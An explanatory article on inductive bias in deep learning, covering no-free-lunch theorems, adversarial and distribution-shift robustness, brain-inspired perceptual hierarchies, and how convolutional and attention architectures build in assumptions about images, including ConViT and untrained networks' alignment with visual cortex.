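# Inductive bias in deep learning, and whether building in the human visual hierarchy makes classifiers more robust

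## Inductive bias, robustness and the human visual hierarchy

An inductive bias is the set of assumptions that leads a learning system to reach one solution rather than others that fit its training data equally well. Every program that learns from examples has one, because a finite set of examples never determines the answer for a new case. In deep learning, the program is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units. Training changes the strengths of the connections between these units, called weights. The network's inductive bias comes partly from how the units connect and partly from how engineers train it.

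Image classifiers are neural networks that assign a label such as "terrier" or "fire engine" to a photograph. The best match or exceed people's accuracy on ordinary test photographs, but they are easier to fool. A change to the pixels too slight for anyone to notice can make a network confidently mislabel an image it had confidently labelled correctly, and fog, blur or an unfamiliar drawing style have often reduced networks' accuracy more than people's. Human vision copes with most of these changes, and neuroscientists and psychologists know a good deal about how it is organised. Researchers have therefore tried building the same organisation into networks as an inductive bias, hoping to make them fail less often where people succeed.

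### Why a learner needs a bias

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave inductive bias its standard definition in a 1980 technical report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. He counted as bias anything, apart from agreement with the training examples, that makes a learner prefer one general rule to another. He used the word neutrally, arguing that a learner without any bias can only memorise the labels it is given and has no grounds for guessing about anything else. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025), a review for astronomers, still builds its account of neural networks on his definition.

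A case small enough to write out in full shows the difficulty. Suppose an object has three features, each either present (1) or absent (0), and the task is to label every object 0 or 1. Three binary features give eight possible objects. A rule has to label all eight, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Each label that a teacher supplies eliminates half of the rules still in play, which leaves 128 after one label, 64 after two and 8 after five. Say the five labels are 0 for the objects 000, 001, 010 and 011, and 1 for the object 100. These eight rules survive, and they label the other three objects as follows:

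| The label is 1 when the first feature is present and... | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| both others are absent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the other two agree | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| the third is absent | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| the second is present or the third is absent | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| the second is absent | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| the second is absent or the third is present | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| the other two are not both present | 1 | 1 | 0 |
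| (no further condition) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every column holds four zeros and four ones, so the five labels don't help predict the remaining objects. A learner that answers 1, 1, 1 makes no mistakes if the bottom rule is true, one mistake under three of the rules, two under another three, and three under the top rule. Any other set of answers gives the same counts. Most people would pick the bottom rule because it is the shortest. That preference is an inductive bias, and it doesn't come from the data. More labels shrink the problem but don't remove it. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives an example with eight bowls of oatmeal, six of them labeled. Four rules fit those labels, and the labels still don't help predict the last two bowls.

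An inductive bias can also lead a learner to the wrong rule. In *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, Gordon and desJardins (1995) imagined a learner that has to work out which blocks stay put on a table. It gets two examples, a small blue cube that stays and a small red sphere that rolls off. A learner biased towards size and colour may conclude that small blue blocks are stable, while one that uses only shape will conclude that cubes are. Both rules fit the examples, but only the shape rule correctly predicts that a small blue sphere will roll off. Photographs contain the same ambiguity. A cat's shape and the texture of its fur usually occur together, so a network can classify training images correctly by relying on either.

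### What no free lunch does and does not imply

The even split in the table is a small instance of the no-free-lunch theorem. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, showed that, loosely speaking, for any two learning algorithms A and B, there are as many target rules on which A has the lower expected error as there are on which B does. The result applies to error on inputs outside the training set, measured by counting right and wrong answers. Under these conditions, cross-validation, the routine practice of choosing the algorithm that does best on held-out examples, does no better overall than choosing the one that does worst.

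The no-free-lunch theorem depends on weighting every target rule equally, which amounts to assuming that each unseen label is an independent coin toss. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) identifies this assumption as the problem, because it means that training data provide no evidence about test labels and nothing can be learned. Wolpert wrote that he was making no claim about how algorithms compare in practice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that he never justified the uniform weighting, and they defend a weaker statement that doesn't need it: for every algorithm that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. This is enough to show that every such algorithm has a bias and that every bias fails in some situation.

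Engineers have often drawn a stronger conclusion, that each kind of problem needs its own specially designed learner. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argued against this in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*. They used Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string of bits. Almost all strings are incompressible. The share that a program can shorten by *k* bits or more is at most 2^(1−*k*), which for *k* = 11 is below one in a thousand. Real datasets compress heavily, so they are not typical of the collection Wolpert averaged over. The group also rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks compressed the labels well enough for the group to prove useful limits on their error, although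 the tables had no spatial structure. A broad preference for simple rules evidently helps a great deal, but the experiment doesn't show how much a more specific preference adds when the data are photographs.

Wolpert's theorem is less relevant to robustness than its reputation suggests. Goldblum and colleagues distinguished a learning problem on which a learner generalises badly from a single adversarial or unusual image on which an otherwise successful model fails. The theorem is about learning problems, so it gives no reason to expect that a good classifier will fail on such images, or that a human-like bias would prevent those failures.

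### Where a network's bias comes from

*The Relativity of Induction* (2020) lists seven sources of inductive bias in a deep network: the architecture, the initial weights, the optimisation algorithm, the training procedure, the rule for stopping early, regularisation (penalties that discourage extreme solutions) and the loss function, which scores the network's errors. Grouping these under architecture, objective and optimiser, and adding the training data, makes classifiers easier to compare.

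A network's architecture is its fixed plan of layers and connections, and an inductive bias that comes from it is an architectural prior. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) describes such a bias as implicit in the design and meant to make the functions the network can compute suit the data better. Depth is the most general example. According to *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020), deep architectures are based on the assumption that complicated functions are compositions of simpler ones. A convolutional neural network (CNN), which applies the same small filters at every image position, adds the assumption that a local pattern means the same thing wherever it occurs.

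The objective is what training rewards. If it scores only the final label, the classifier can use any visual evidence that yields the label. An extra term can favour small weights or, in some experiments on brain-like vision, internal activity that resembles brain recordings.

The optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, can favour some solutions over others that score equally well on the objective. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) treats this implicit bias as central, because deep networks are flexible enough to represent almost any function. For example, the equation *w*₁ + 2*w*₂ = 5 has infinitely many solutions, including (5, 0) and (1, 2). Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that most reduces the error. Starting from (0, 0), it moves them along the line through (1, 2) and stops there. This solution has the smallest sum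 of squared weights, although the objective includes no preference for small weights.

Data fit awkwardly in this group, because Mitchell defined bias by contrast with them. But people can build assumptions into the data they choose. An engineer who adds a mirrored copy of every photograph assumes that swapping left and right does not change the label, and could have built the same assumption into the architecture. Adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from images altered to mislead it, likewise uses the training set to convey an assumption about which changes should not affect the label.

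*From convolutional neural networks to models of higher-level cognition (and back again)* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2021) describes much of deep learning research as a search for the connectivity, architecture and objective that together give the right inductive biases. This is good engineering, but it makes it hard to isolate causes. If a laboratory rewires a network to resemble the brain and also trains it longer or on differently altered images, any of these changes could explain a gain in robustness.

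### Restrictions and soft priors

An inductive bias can either rule solutions out or rank them. Gordon and desJardins drew a similar distinction between representational bias, which fixes the set of rules a learner can express, and procedural bias, which fixes the order in which it searches them. They called a representational bias strong if the set is small and correct if the set contains the true rule. A learner with a strong, correct bias needs much less data. If the bias is incorrect, the learner cannot find the true rule however much data it has, because that rule is not in the set. A soft prior, which only ranks solutions, is less risky because training can override it.

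Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, illustrates the soft kind with curve fitting. One way to avoid wild curves is to allow only straight lines or parabolas. Another is to allow a polynomial of high order and charge more for the higher terms, by minimising

−log *p*(*y* | *f*(*x*, *w*)) + Σⱼ γʲ*w*ⱼ², with γ > 1.

The first part measures how badly the curve fits the data. In the second part, *w*ⱼ is the coefficient of *x*ʲ, and the penalty on it grows with *j*. If γ is 2, the penalty on a coefficient of *x*¹⁰ is 512 times the penalty on an equal coefficient of *x*. If the points lie on a line, the good fit with the smallest penalty is a line; otherwise, the fit uses higher terms. In Wilson's tests on three problems of varying complexity, a 15th-order polynomial with this penalty did as well as or better than both a 2nd-order polynomial and an unpenalised 15th-order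 one at every training set size he tried.

Restrictions in an architecture can be softened in the same way. Wilson's standard example of a restriction is the CNN, which is a fully connected network with most of the connections deleted and many of the rest forced to share weights. An engineer could instead keep all the connections and penalise any departure from the convolutional pattern. Residual pathway priors, a method from 2021, are a more practical way to do this. By Wilson's account, they often matched networks with an exact built-in symmetry when the data had that symmetry, and clearly beat them when the data had it only approximately or not at all. A property built into an architecture also may not hold fully in practice. Wilson cites a 2023 result that vision transformers (ViTs), which cut an image into patches and relate them by attention, can respond to a shifted image more consistently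 after training than CNNs do, even though only CNNs are designed to have that consistency.

A theorem explains why a preference can do the work of a restriction. Let *R* be a rule's error rate on new examples and *R̂* its error rate on *n* training examples. Before seeing any data, give every possible rule *h* a weight *P*(*h*), with the weights summing to at most 1. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

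*R*(*h*) ≤ *R̂*(*h*) + √[ (ln(1/*P*(*h*)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n* ].

The formula depends on the weight of the rule that training arrives at, not on the number of possible rules. With 50,000 training images and δ = 0.01, a rule of weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ can do at most about 8 percentage points worse on new images than in training. For a rule of weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ the limit is 83 points, which is almost useless. A preference that gives high weight to the rule training arrives at therefore makes the guarantee much stronger. The theorem applies only to new images from the same source as the training images, so it doesn't cover fog, sketches or tampering.

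Soft biases also matter outside vision. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to critics in a dispute over language models and linguistics, argues that hard limits on what large networks can represent shape their inductive bias less than the soft constraints within those limits. This suggests asking whether each brain-like vision design forbids the unwanted solution or only makes it less likely, so that training can still bring it back.

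### Three kinds of robustness

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a classifier err. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual formal definition. An altered version *x′* of an image *x* is a valid adversarial example if the distance between the two is at most some limit ε and the classifier gets *x′* wrong. The limit is a proxy for the requirement that the change not alter what the image shows.

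A common choice is ε = 8/255 per pixel. Digital images usually store red, green and blue brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so each number can change by at most 8, about 3 per cent of the range. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 150,528 of these numbers, and all of them can change at once. Another convention limits the overall length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. With brightness scaled from 0 to 1, changing every number by 8/255 gives a length of about 12. Two different photographs from ImageNet, the collection of over a million labelled pictures used in most of this research, are typically about 130 apart, according to the essay *Adversarial Examples*.

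Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest perturbation found within the limit. Computing the true worst case is usually intractable, so testers search for it, and failing to find a damaging perturbation is little evidence that none exists. A reported robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the real one. Random testing can't replace this search. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, which a million random tests would have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of catching. They also concede that such perturbation limits match real threats poorly. A model that passes the test may still be vulnerable to more realistic tampering, and one that fails almost certainly is.

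Common corruptions are image damage that isn't designed to fool the model, such as noise, blur, fog and compression. The usual measure is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019. It applies 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to the ImageNet validation photographs. A model's score for each type is the sum of its error rates over the five levels, divided by the same sum for AlexNet, a CNN from 2012. The average of the 15 scores is the mean corruption error, and lower is better. The benchmark's rules exclude these corruptions from training, because training on them gives a model an advantage that has little to do with its architecture.

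Distribution shift is any difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is used on. Researchers study its effects with substitute test sets. ImageNetV2 repeats the original collection procedure with new photographs, ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings of the same categories, and ObjectNet shows household objects from odd angles and in unexpected rooms. Accuracy on such a set can be a misleading measure of robustness, because models that do better on the original test set also tend to do better on the shifted one. In 2020, Taori and colleagues therefore proposed reporting effective robustness. They fit a trend line through ordinary models to predict accuracy on the shifted set from accuracy on the original set, and a model's effective robustness is how far its accuracy on the shifted set exceeds that prediction.

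A classifier that is more robust on one of these measures is not necessarily more robust on the others, so a claim of robustness means little unless it names the test. Fog degrades an image in the same way whichever classifier is used, while an adversarial perturbation exploits a particular classifier's weaknesses. A sketch may remove the texture a model relied on without degrading the image.

### Gradient masking and adaptive evaluation

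Most searches for adversarial perturbations follow the gradient, which measures how the classifier's loss would change with a tiny change to each pixel. Some models make the gradient useless for this search, a problem called gradient masking. Their output may be almost flat around an image and then change abruptly a little further off, or random noise inside the network may scramble the gradient. The search then fails, and the model scores well even though the adversarial perturbations still exist.

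The remedy is adaptive evaluation, which means designing the test for the particular defence. Carlini and colleagues hold that the evaluator should know everything about how the defence works, ask why a standard test might fail on it, and then try as hard as possible to prove the defence ineffective. Standard tests are not enough on their own, because researchers developed and tuned them on earlier defences. Other researchers soon showed that most defences published up to 2019 had rested on faulty or incomplete evaluations.

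One can also check the test itself by raising the limit on how much the image can change. With a large enough limit, any image can become any other, so robust accuracy must collapse. If it stays high, the search for adversarial images is broken. Results for brain-inspired networks deserve particular suspicion because random firing noise, feedback loops and processing at several resolutions can all disturb gradients.

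The disagreement between human and machine vision is itself of interest for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Stanislav Fort, a researcher whose own multi-scale defence has since undergone independent re-tests, argues that adversarial examples are a small case of a larger problem. People cannot write down how they classify images, so they convey it to a machine through labelled examples. The machine then agrees with them almost everywhere, but some gross disagreements remain, which are almost never found by chance but are easy to find by deliberate search. Fort reasons that human values have to reach AI systems by a similarly indirect route, so failure in the simpler case of vision is a bad sign for the harder one. *Adversarial Examples* accepts the framing but is more hopeful, because attacks on some adversarially trained classifiers produce images that change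 people's answers too. In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai objected that the standard remedy does not transfer. One can assume that a small enough change to an image leaves its correct label unchanged, but there is no agreed range within which the same holds for the actions of a powerful AI system, and no ready supply of correct labels. The analogy is a good reason to study the mismatch in vision, but a weaker reason to expect that a solution there would work elsewhere.

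### What "perceptual hierarchy" can mean

The term "human perceptual hierarchy" can refer to three different structures, and a network can have any one of them without the others.

The processing hierarchy is the anatomical sequence of stages from the retina through the cortical areas V1, V2 and V4 to inferior temporal cortex (IT), whose activity supports object recognition. The idea builds on recordings that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel made from the visual cortex of cats in 1962. Simple cells responded to an edge or bar of a certain orientation at a certain place. Complex cells responded to the same orientation over a range of places, and Hubel and Wiesel proposed that each complex cell pools the output of many simple cells. In 1991, Daniel Felleman and David Van Essen extended the scheme to the whole visual system of the macaque. They compiled 305 connections among 32 cortical areas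 and ranked the areas by the layers of cortex in which the connections begin and end. Most of the links they could check ran in both directions, so later areas also send signals back to earlier ones.

CNNs already partly resemble this sequence. Battleday and colleagues reported in their review that early CNN layers tended to best predict activity in early visual areas, and deeper layers tended to best predict activity in later ones. But an ordinary CNN runs only from input to label and lacks the visual system's return connections.

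The part-whole hierarchy divides the object in view into features, parts and a global form. In Irving Biederman's theory of recognition by components (1987), people recognise an object by breaking it into simple volumes such as cylinders, bricks and cones. He called these volumes geons and argued that about 36 kinds would suffice, and that two or three in the right arrangement are usually enough to identify an object. A mug and a bucket can have the same two geons and differ only in where the handle attaches.

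In Biederman's account, people perceive an object's parts before the whole, but David Navon's 1977 experiments suggest the opposite order. He showed people large letters made up of small ones, such as a big H composed of little S's. When they had to name the large letter, the small ones made no difference. When they had to name the small letters, a conflicting large letter slowed them down. Navon concluded that people perceive the global form before the detail. Kinchla and Wolfe found in 1979 that this effect reverses when the large letter fills enough of the visual field.

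Navon's order, global before local, is the opposite of the order in a CNN, whose first layers respond to a few neighbouring pixels and whose later layers combine those responses over wider regions. The anatomy of V1 looks more like the CNN. To reconcile the two, Shaul Hochstein and Merav Ahissar proposed in 2002 that the brain first processes signals from local to global without awareness, and that conscious perception then starts at the global level and works back to the details. If they are right, a network that copies only the local-to-global pass leaves out the part of the process that Navon measured.

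The category hierarchy is the nesting of concepts, such as terrier within dog within animal, and does not involve space or stages of processing. Eleanor Rosch and colleagues showed in 1976 that people favour a middle level of such hierarchies and are quicker to call a picture a dog than a terrier or an animal. ImageNet took its labels from WordNet, a dictionary organised as such a hierarchy, but the usual training objective ignores the nesting. It depends only on the probability the network assigns to the correct label, so it penalises mistaking a terrier for a spaniel exactly as much as mistaking it for a fire engine.

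## How network architectures build in assumptions about images

A CNN's architecture contains information about how images are organised that the usual training objective lacks. The architecture determines which connections exist and which of them must have equal weights. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* describes this information as hardcoded spatial knowledge and credits it with allowing CNNs to generalise well from small datasets. Counting the weights shows roughly how severe the restrictions are.

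### Locality and weight sharing

A fully connected layer has a separate weight for each pair of input and output. If it turns a greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels into another 32 by 32 grid of numbers, it has 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs, and therefore 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 weights. The layer's design doesn't specify which pixels are neighbours, so it could learn a task just as well if someone scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way.

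If each output connects only to the 3 by 3 square of inputs around the same position, with a border of zeros to fill in the squares at the edge, the layer needs nine weights for each of its 1,024 outputs, or 9,216 in total. That is about 114 times fewer than when every output connects to every input. The reduction comes entirely from locality, the assumption that the most useful information about a point in an image lies close to it. This is mostly true of photographs, since neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same surface and a sharp change between them often marks an edge. But the layer still has a separate filter for each of the 1,024 positions, so it could learn to detect vertical edges in the top left corner while missing them in the bottom right.

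Weight sharing uses the same nine weights at all 1,024 positions in the image, instead of a separate set for each, which reduces the total from 9,216 weights to 9. It assumes that a pattern worth detecting in one place is worth detecting everywhere. It also gives each filter more training data, because every position in a photograph helps to train the same filter. The assumption suits holiday photographs better than passport photographs, in which the eyes are always in roughly the same place and a filter just for that place might be useful. Real layers apply many filters at once, and each filter's output is called a channel. A layer with 64 input channels and 64 output channels needs 9 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 shared weights.

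Locality has a clear counterpart in the brain, where each V1 cell responds to a small part of the visual field. But *Towards biologically plausible convolutional networks* calls CNNs somewhat problematic as models of the visual system because biological networks do not share weights. Insects may come closer to weight sharing. *Neuronal parts list and wiring diagram for a visual system* describes the fruit fly's optic lobe as a nearly literal convolutional network, with the same cell types repeated across a regular hexagonal lattice. Rearing flies in the dark changes their visual behaviour only subtly, so this repeated wiring probably comes mostly from evolution rather than visual experience.

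### Equivariance and what downsampling does to it

Weight sharing gives a convolution a property called translation equivariance: shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. In symbols, f(T*x*) = T f(*x*), where f is the layer and T is the shift. The proof takes one line. Consider a single row of pixels, with *x*(*i*) as the brightness at position *i* and *w*(*d*) as the filter's weight for the pixel *d* places away. The layer computes

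f(*x*)(*i*) = Σ_d *w*(*d*) *x*(*i* + *d*).

If T moves the image *t* pixels to the right, then (T*x*)(*i*) = *x*(*i* − *t*), and

f(T*x*)(*i*) = Σ_d *w*(*d*) *x*(*i* + *d* − *t*) = f(*x*)(*i* − *t*) = (T f(*x*))(*i*).

The middle step works because *w*(*d*) is the same at every position. With a separate filter for each position, the left side would use the weights for position *i* and the right side those for position *i* − *t*, which would generally differ. So equivariance comes from weight sharing, not locality. It still holds after the nonlinearity that usually follows, such as a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero at each position separately. It fails at the borders, because a shift moves some pixels out of the picture and brings others in.

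Invariance is a stronger condition, g(T*x*) = g(*x*), meaning that the output doesn't change at all. Outlining a terrier in an image requires equivariance, since the outline should move with the dog, whereas just naming the terrier requires invariance. Averaging an equivariant layer's outputs over all positions produces invariance, because the average doesn't depend on where the high values are.

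Most CNNs also downsample, keeping only some of a layer's outputs. Suppose a row of outputs is 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 0, where the 1 marks an edge, and the next layer keeps only the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers. The result is 0 1 0 0. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, the result is 0 0 0 0 and the edge is lost. If it moves two pixels, the result is 0 0 1 0, and the edge reappears in the correct place.

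Max pooling, which keeps the larger number from each pair, prevents the edge from vanishing but still distorts the pattern. Two edges at positions 2 and 5 give 1 0 1 0, with a gap between them. Shifted one pixel to the right, they give 0 1 1 0, with no gap. A typical classifier halves the width of the image five times, from 224 to 7. It is then guaranteed to be equivariant only to shifts by multiples of 32 pixels in each direction, which is one in 1,024 possible shifts. Blurring the outputs slightly before discarding any reduces the problem but loses some detail. These failures help explain the result Wilson cites, that trained ViTs can respond to shifted images more consistently than CNNs do.

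### Depth and receptive fields

The region of the image that an output depends on is called its receptive field. With 3 by 3 filters, the receptive field of a first-layer output is 3 by 3 pixels. Each output of the second layer depends on nine outputs of the first, which together cover 5 by 5 pixels, and a third layer extends this to 7 by 7. For *L* layers of *K* by *K* filters, the receptive field is 1 + *L*(*K* − 1) pixels wide.

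With one channel, the three layers have 3 × 9 = 27 weights, while a single 7 by 7 filter covering the same region has 49. Having fewer weights also restricts what the layers can compute. If they only took weighted sums, they would be equivalent to one 7 by 7 filter, but 27 weights cannot produce every possible set of 49. With a ReLU between layers, the stack is no longer equivalent to a single filter and can compute things that one can't. For example, it can respond equally to a dark corner on a light background and a light corner on a dark one. A single filter can't, because reversing the contrast reverses the sign of its output.

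A stack of small filters thus builds in the assumptions that large patterns are arrangements of smaller ones and that the same small patterns appear in many large ones. Engineers adopted this design because it worked, and theorists have since worked out conditions under which such a composition makes learning easier. *Could simplified stimuli change how the brain performs visual search tasks?* recounts how VGG16, a CNN from 2014, improved on AlexNet by adding layers and using much smaller filters.

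If each layer widens the receptive field by two pixels, a network needs 112 layers to span an image 224 pixels wide. Downsampling reduces the number of layers needed, because after each halving of resolution, a step of one position covers twice as many pixels of the original image. Downsampling therefore lets a network of moderate depth combine distant parts of an object, although it also damages equivariance. *Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements* notes that receptive fields in AlexNet grow from layer to layer, similar to those in the primate visual system.

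### From the Neocognitron to modern CNNs

Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, combined these ideas in 1980 in a network called the Neocognitron. He based its design on Hubel and Wiesel's work. Layers of S-cells, named after simple cells, detected a pattern at a particular place, and all the S-cells in one sheet had the same incoming weights. Layers of C-cells, named after complex cells, pooled the S-cells over a small neighbourhood, so that a small shift of the pattern made little difference. Fukushima alternated the two types three times. He then showed the network the numerals 0 to 4 repeatedly, without labels. Whenever an S-cell responded most strongly, he strengthened its active connections and copied the change to the rest of its sheet. The network came to respond differently to each numeral, even when he moved or distorted it.

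HMAX, which Maximilian Riesenhuber and Tomaso Poggio published in 1999, was mainly a model of the brain, though it could also recognise objects. It addressed how cells in IT can be selective for an object and yet tolerate changes in its size and position. Like the Neocognitron, it alternated template matching with pooling, but its pooling cells took the maximum of their inputs instead of a sum. Suppose four detectors for the same feature at neighbouring places respond with 0.9, 0, 0 and 0 to one image and with 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0 to another. The sum is 0.9 for both images, so it doesn't distinguish one good match from three poor ones. The maximum is 0.9 for the first image and 0.3 for the second. Clutter around an object therefore disturbs a maximum less than a sum.

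Modern CNNs kept this alternation but changed how the filters are determined. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained local, shared filters on handwritten zip codes by backpropagation, which works backwards from the final error to find how each weight should change. AlexNet applied the same method to ImageNet in 2012 with far more data and computing power. Training now produced whatever filters helped predict the labels, and only the pattern of connections still came from Hubel and Wiesel. Capsule networks were later designed to keep the information about position that pooling discards.

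Some CNNs copy the processing hierarchy more closely. CORnet has four stages that stand for the visual areas V1, V2, V4 and IT. *Deep neural networks and visuo-semantic models explain complementary components of human ventral-stream* describes two versions of it. In the simpler one, each area is a single convolution followed by a ReLU and max pooling. The other adds recurrent connections within each area but no feedback from later areas to earlier ones.

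### What attention assumes and leaves out

A ViT typically cuts a 224 by 224 image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. An attention layer then computes three new vectors from each patch, called its query, key and value. To update patch *i*, the layer multiplies its query with the key of every patch *j*, which gives a score *s*ᵢⱼ for each pair. It converts the scores into proportions that sum to 1,

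*a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ᵢₖ),

and outputs the average of all the values in these proportions. With only three patches and scores of 2, 0 and 0, the proportions would be about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Several such calculations, called heads, run side by side with different weights, and the layer combines their results.

*Transformers in Vision* (2021), a survey, points out that a convolution applies the same filter to every image after training, while attention calculates its filter from each image. Attention still shares some weights, because the same weights produce the queries, keys and values of all patches. But it drops locality altogether, so patches with related content can influence each other at any distance, from the first layer on.

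Self-attention also ignores the order of the patches. If they are shuffled, the outputs are the same vectors in the new order. A classifier that averaged these vectors would give a photograph of a face the same label after its patches were shuffled, as long as the pixels within each patch stayed in place. ViTs therefore need information about position. With absolute encoding, the network adds a learned vector for each location to the patch there. These vectors don't initially indicate that location 15 is next to location 16, so the network has to learn the layout of the grid from the training images. With relative encoding, the attention score depends on the offset between two patches, which restores the assumption that a pattern means the same thing everywhere in the image.

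Relative encoding is enough to make attention at least as expressive as convolution. Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2019), in *On the Relationship between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers*, proved that a layer with *K*² heads can reproduce any *K* by *K* convolution, as long as each head can output enough channels. Their proof assigns one head to each position in the filter. The head ignores the content of the image and scores a pixel at offset δ by

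−α‖δ − Δ‖² + a constant,

where Δ is the head's assigned offset and α sets how sharply it concentrates there. At α = 1 a pixel next to the target gets 37 per cent as much weight as the target itself. At α = 10 it gets less than one part in 20,000, so the head in effect copies a single pixel. Nine heads copy the nine pixels of a 3 by 3 square, and the layer multiplies each by its own weights and adds the results, which is a convolution. *Can Vision Transformers Perform Convolution?* (2021) extended the proof to patches and showed that the number of heads it requires cannot be reduced. By its formula, nine heads suffice for any filter up to 33 pixels wide when the patches are 16 pixels wide.

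Cordonnier and colleagues tested whether attention learns to imitate convolution during training, since the proof shows only that it can. They trained six-layer attention networks on CIFAR-10, a small standard dataset of low-resolution photographs in ten classes. In the first layers, many heads learned to attend to individual pixels in a grid around the one they were updating, much as in the proof, while heads in deeper layers attended to wider areas. A version whose heads could use only position, in the form given above, reached 93.8 per cent accuracy, the same as a standard CNN. The most flexible version, which learned its own position codes and also used content, did worst, at 87.1 per cent. The group found it harder to train, probably because it had over twice as many weights, and they had not set out to maximise accuracy.

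### ConViT, a soft convolutional prior

D'Ascoli, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *ConViT*, tried to give a ViT the benefit of locality without the restriction. In each head of the first ten of its twelve layers, they mixed two sets of attention proportions, one calculated from content and one from position:

*a*ᵢⱼ = (1 − *g*) × content proportion + *g* × position proportion.

The number *g* is a gate between 0 and 1 that training can raise or lower freely. It starts at about 0.73, with the heads arranged as in Cordonnier's proof, so the network begins close to a CNN.

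The group compared it with DeiT, a ViT without these changes, on fractions of ImageNet. They made proportionally more training passes through the smaller fractions, so each network processed the same total number of images.

| Share of ImageNet's training images | DeiT accuracy | ConViT accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34.8% | 47.8% |
| 10% | 48.0% | 59.6% |
| 30% | 66.1% | 73.7% |
| 50% | 74.6% | 78.2% |
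| 100% | 79.9% | 81.4% |

ConViT's advantage shrinks from 13 points to 1.5 as the training set grows, as expected if the prior replaces information the model would otherwise learn from data. The ConViT in the table had 27 million weights and the DeiT 22 million, but in a second comparison at equal size, on a tenth of the data, the gap was 11.9 points. Adding attention by position accounted for 6.8 of those points, and the convolutional starting point and adjustable gate together accounted for the other 5.1. On the full dataset those two features added 0.6 points, so locality at the start of training helps mainly when images are scarce.

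The gates also show how far training overrode the prior. Their average value fell in every layer and reached roughly zero in layers 6 to 10, while some heads in the first five layers kept relying on position. The ordinary DeiT became more local in all its layers during the first few epochs (passes through the training images), then its upper layers became less local again. Both networks ended up with some local processing in their early layers and wider processing in later ones, although only one started that way. *Transformed CNNs* (2021) takes the same approach from the other direction, converting already trained convolutional layers into attention layers.

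### Untrained networks and the visual cortex

If convolutional wiring builds in useful assumptions about images, some of their effect should be detectable before any training. Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner of Johns Hopkins University tested this against brain recordings in *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. They built dozens of fully connected networks, ViTs and CNNs with random weights, and expanded the last layer of each by orders of magnitude. SciTechDaily reported that they compared the networks' responses to pictures of objects, people and animals with the brain activity of humans and other primates viewing the same pictures.

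The comparison used a linear mapping to predict each recorded response as a weighted sum of the network's outputs. The researchers left the networks untrained but fitted these weights to the brain data. The recordings came from single cells in macaque V4 and IT and from fMRI scans of people, which measure brain activity indirectly through blood flow. According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, widening the last layer helped fully connected networks and ViTs a little and CNNs far more. Some untrained CNNs rivalled an AlexNet trained on ImageNet at predicting responses in macaque IT. On the human data, the best untrained CNNs came close to AlexNet in early visual cortex but reached only about 70 per cent of its score in higher areas. Fully connected networks and ViTs remained well behind CNNs even with the same number of outputs.

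Two further experiments link the result to the architecture. When the team scrambled the pixels, so that each filter sampled scattered points instead of a compact square, the CNNs predicted cortex less well and gained less from widening. Since the number of weights stayed about the same, locality must have contributed to the score. Removing the ReLUs also made the predictions much worse, and widening the networks no longer improved them. In the journal's commentary, *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment*, Wang and Ponce (2025) concluded that structure alone can help explain the alignment.

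Other studies also found that architecture explains less in the later areas. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, compared nine architectures with fMRI responses to 62 object images and found that trained networks explained 57 per cent more of the explainable variation in human IT than untrained ones. Farahat's doctoral thesis (2025) reports that random-weight CNNs predict responses well in early visual cortex but not in late. *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* seems to conflict with these findings, because its random-weight CNNs scored above trained classifiers, but an evolutionary search had selected those architectures for their resemblance to brain data.

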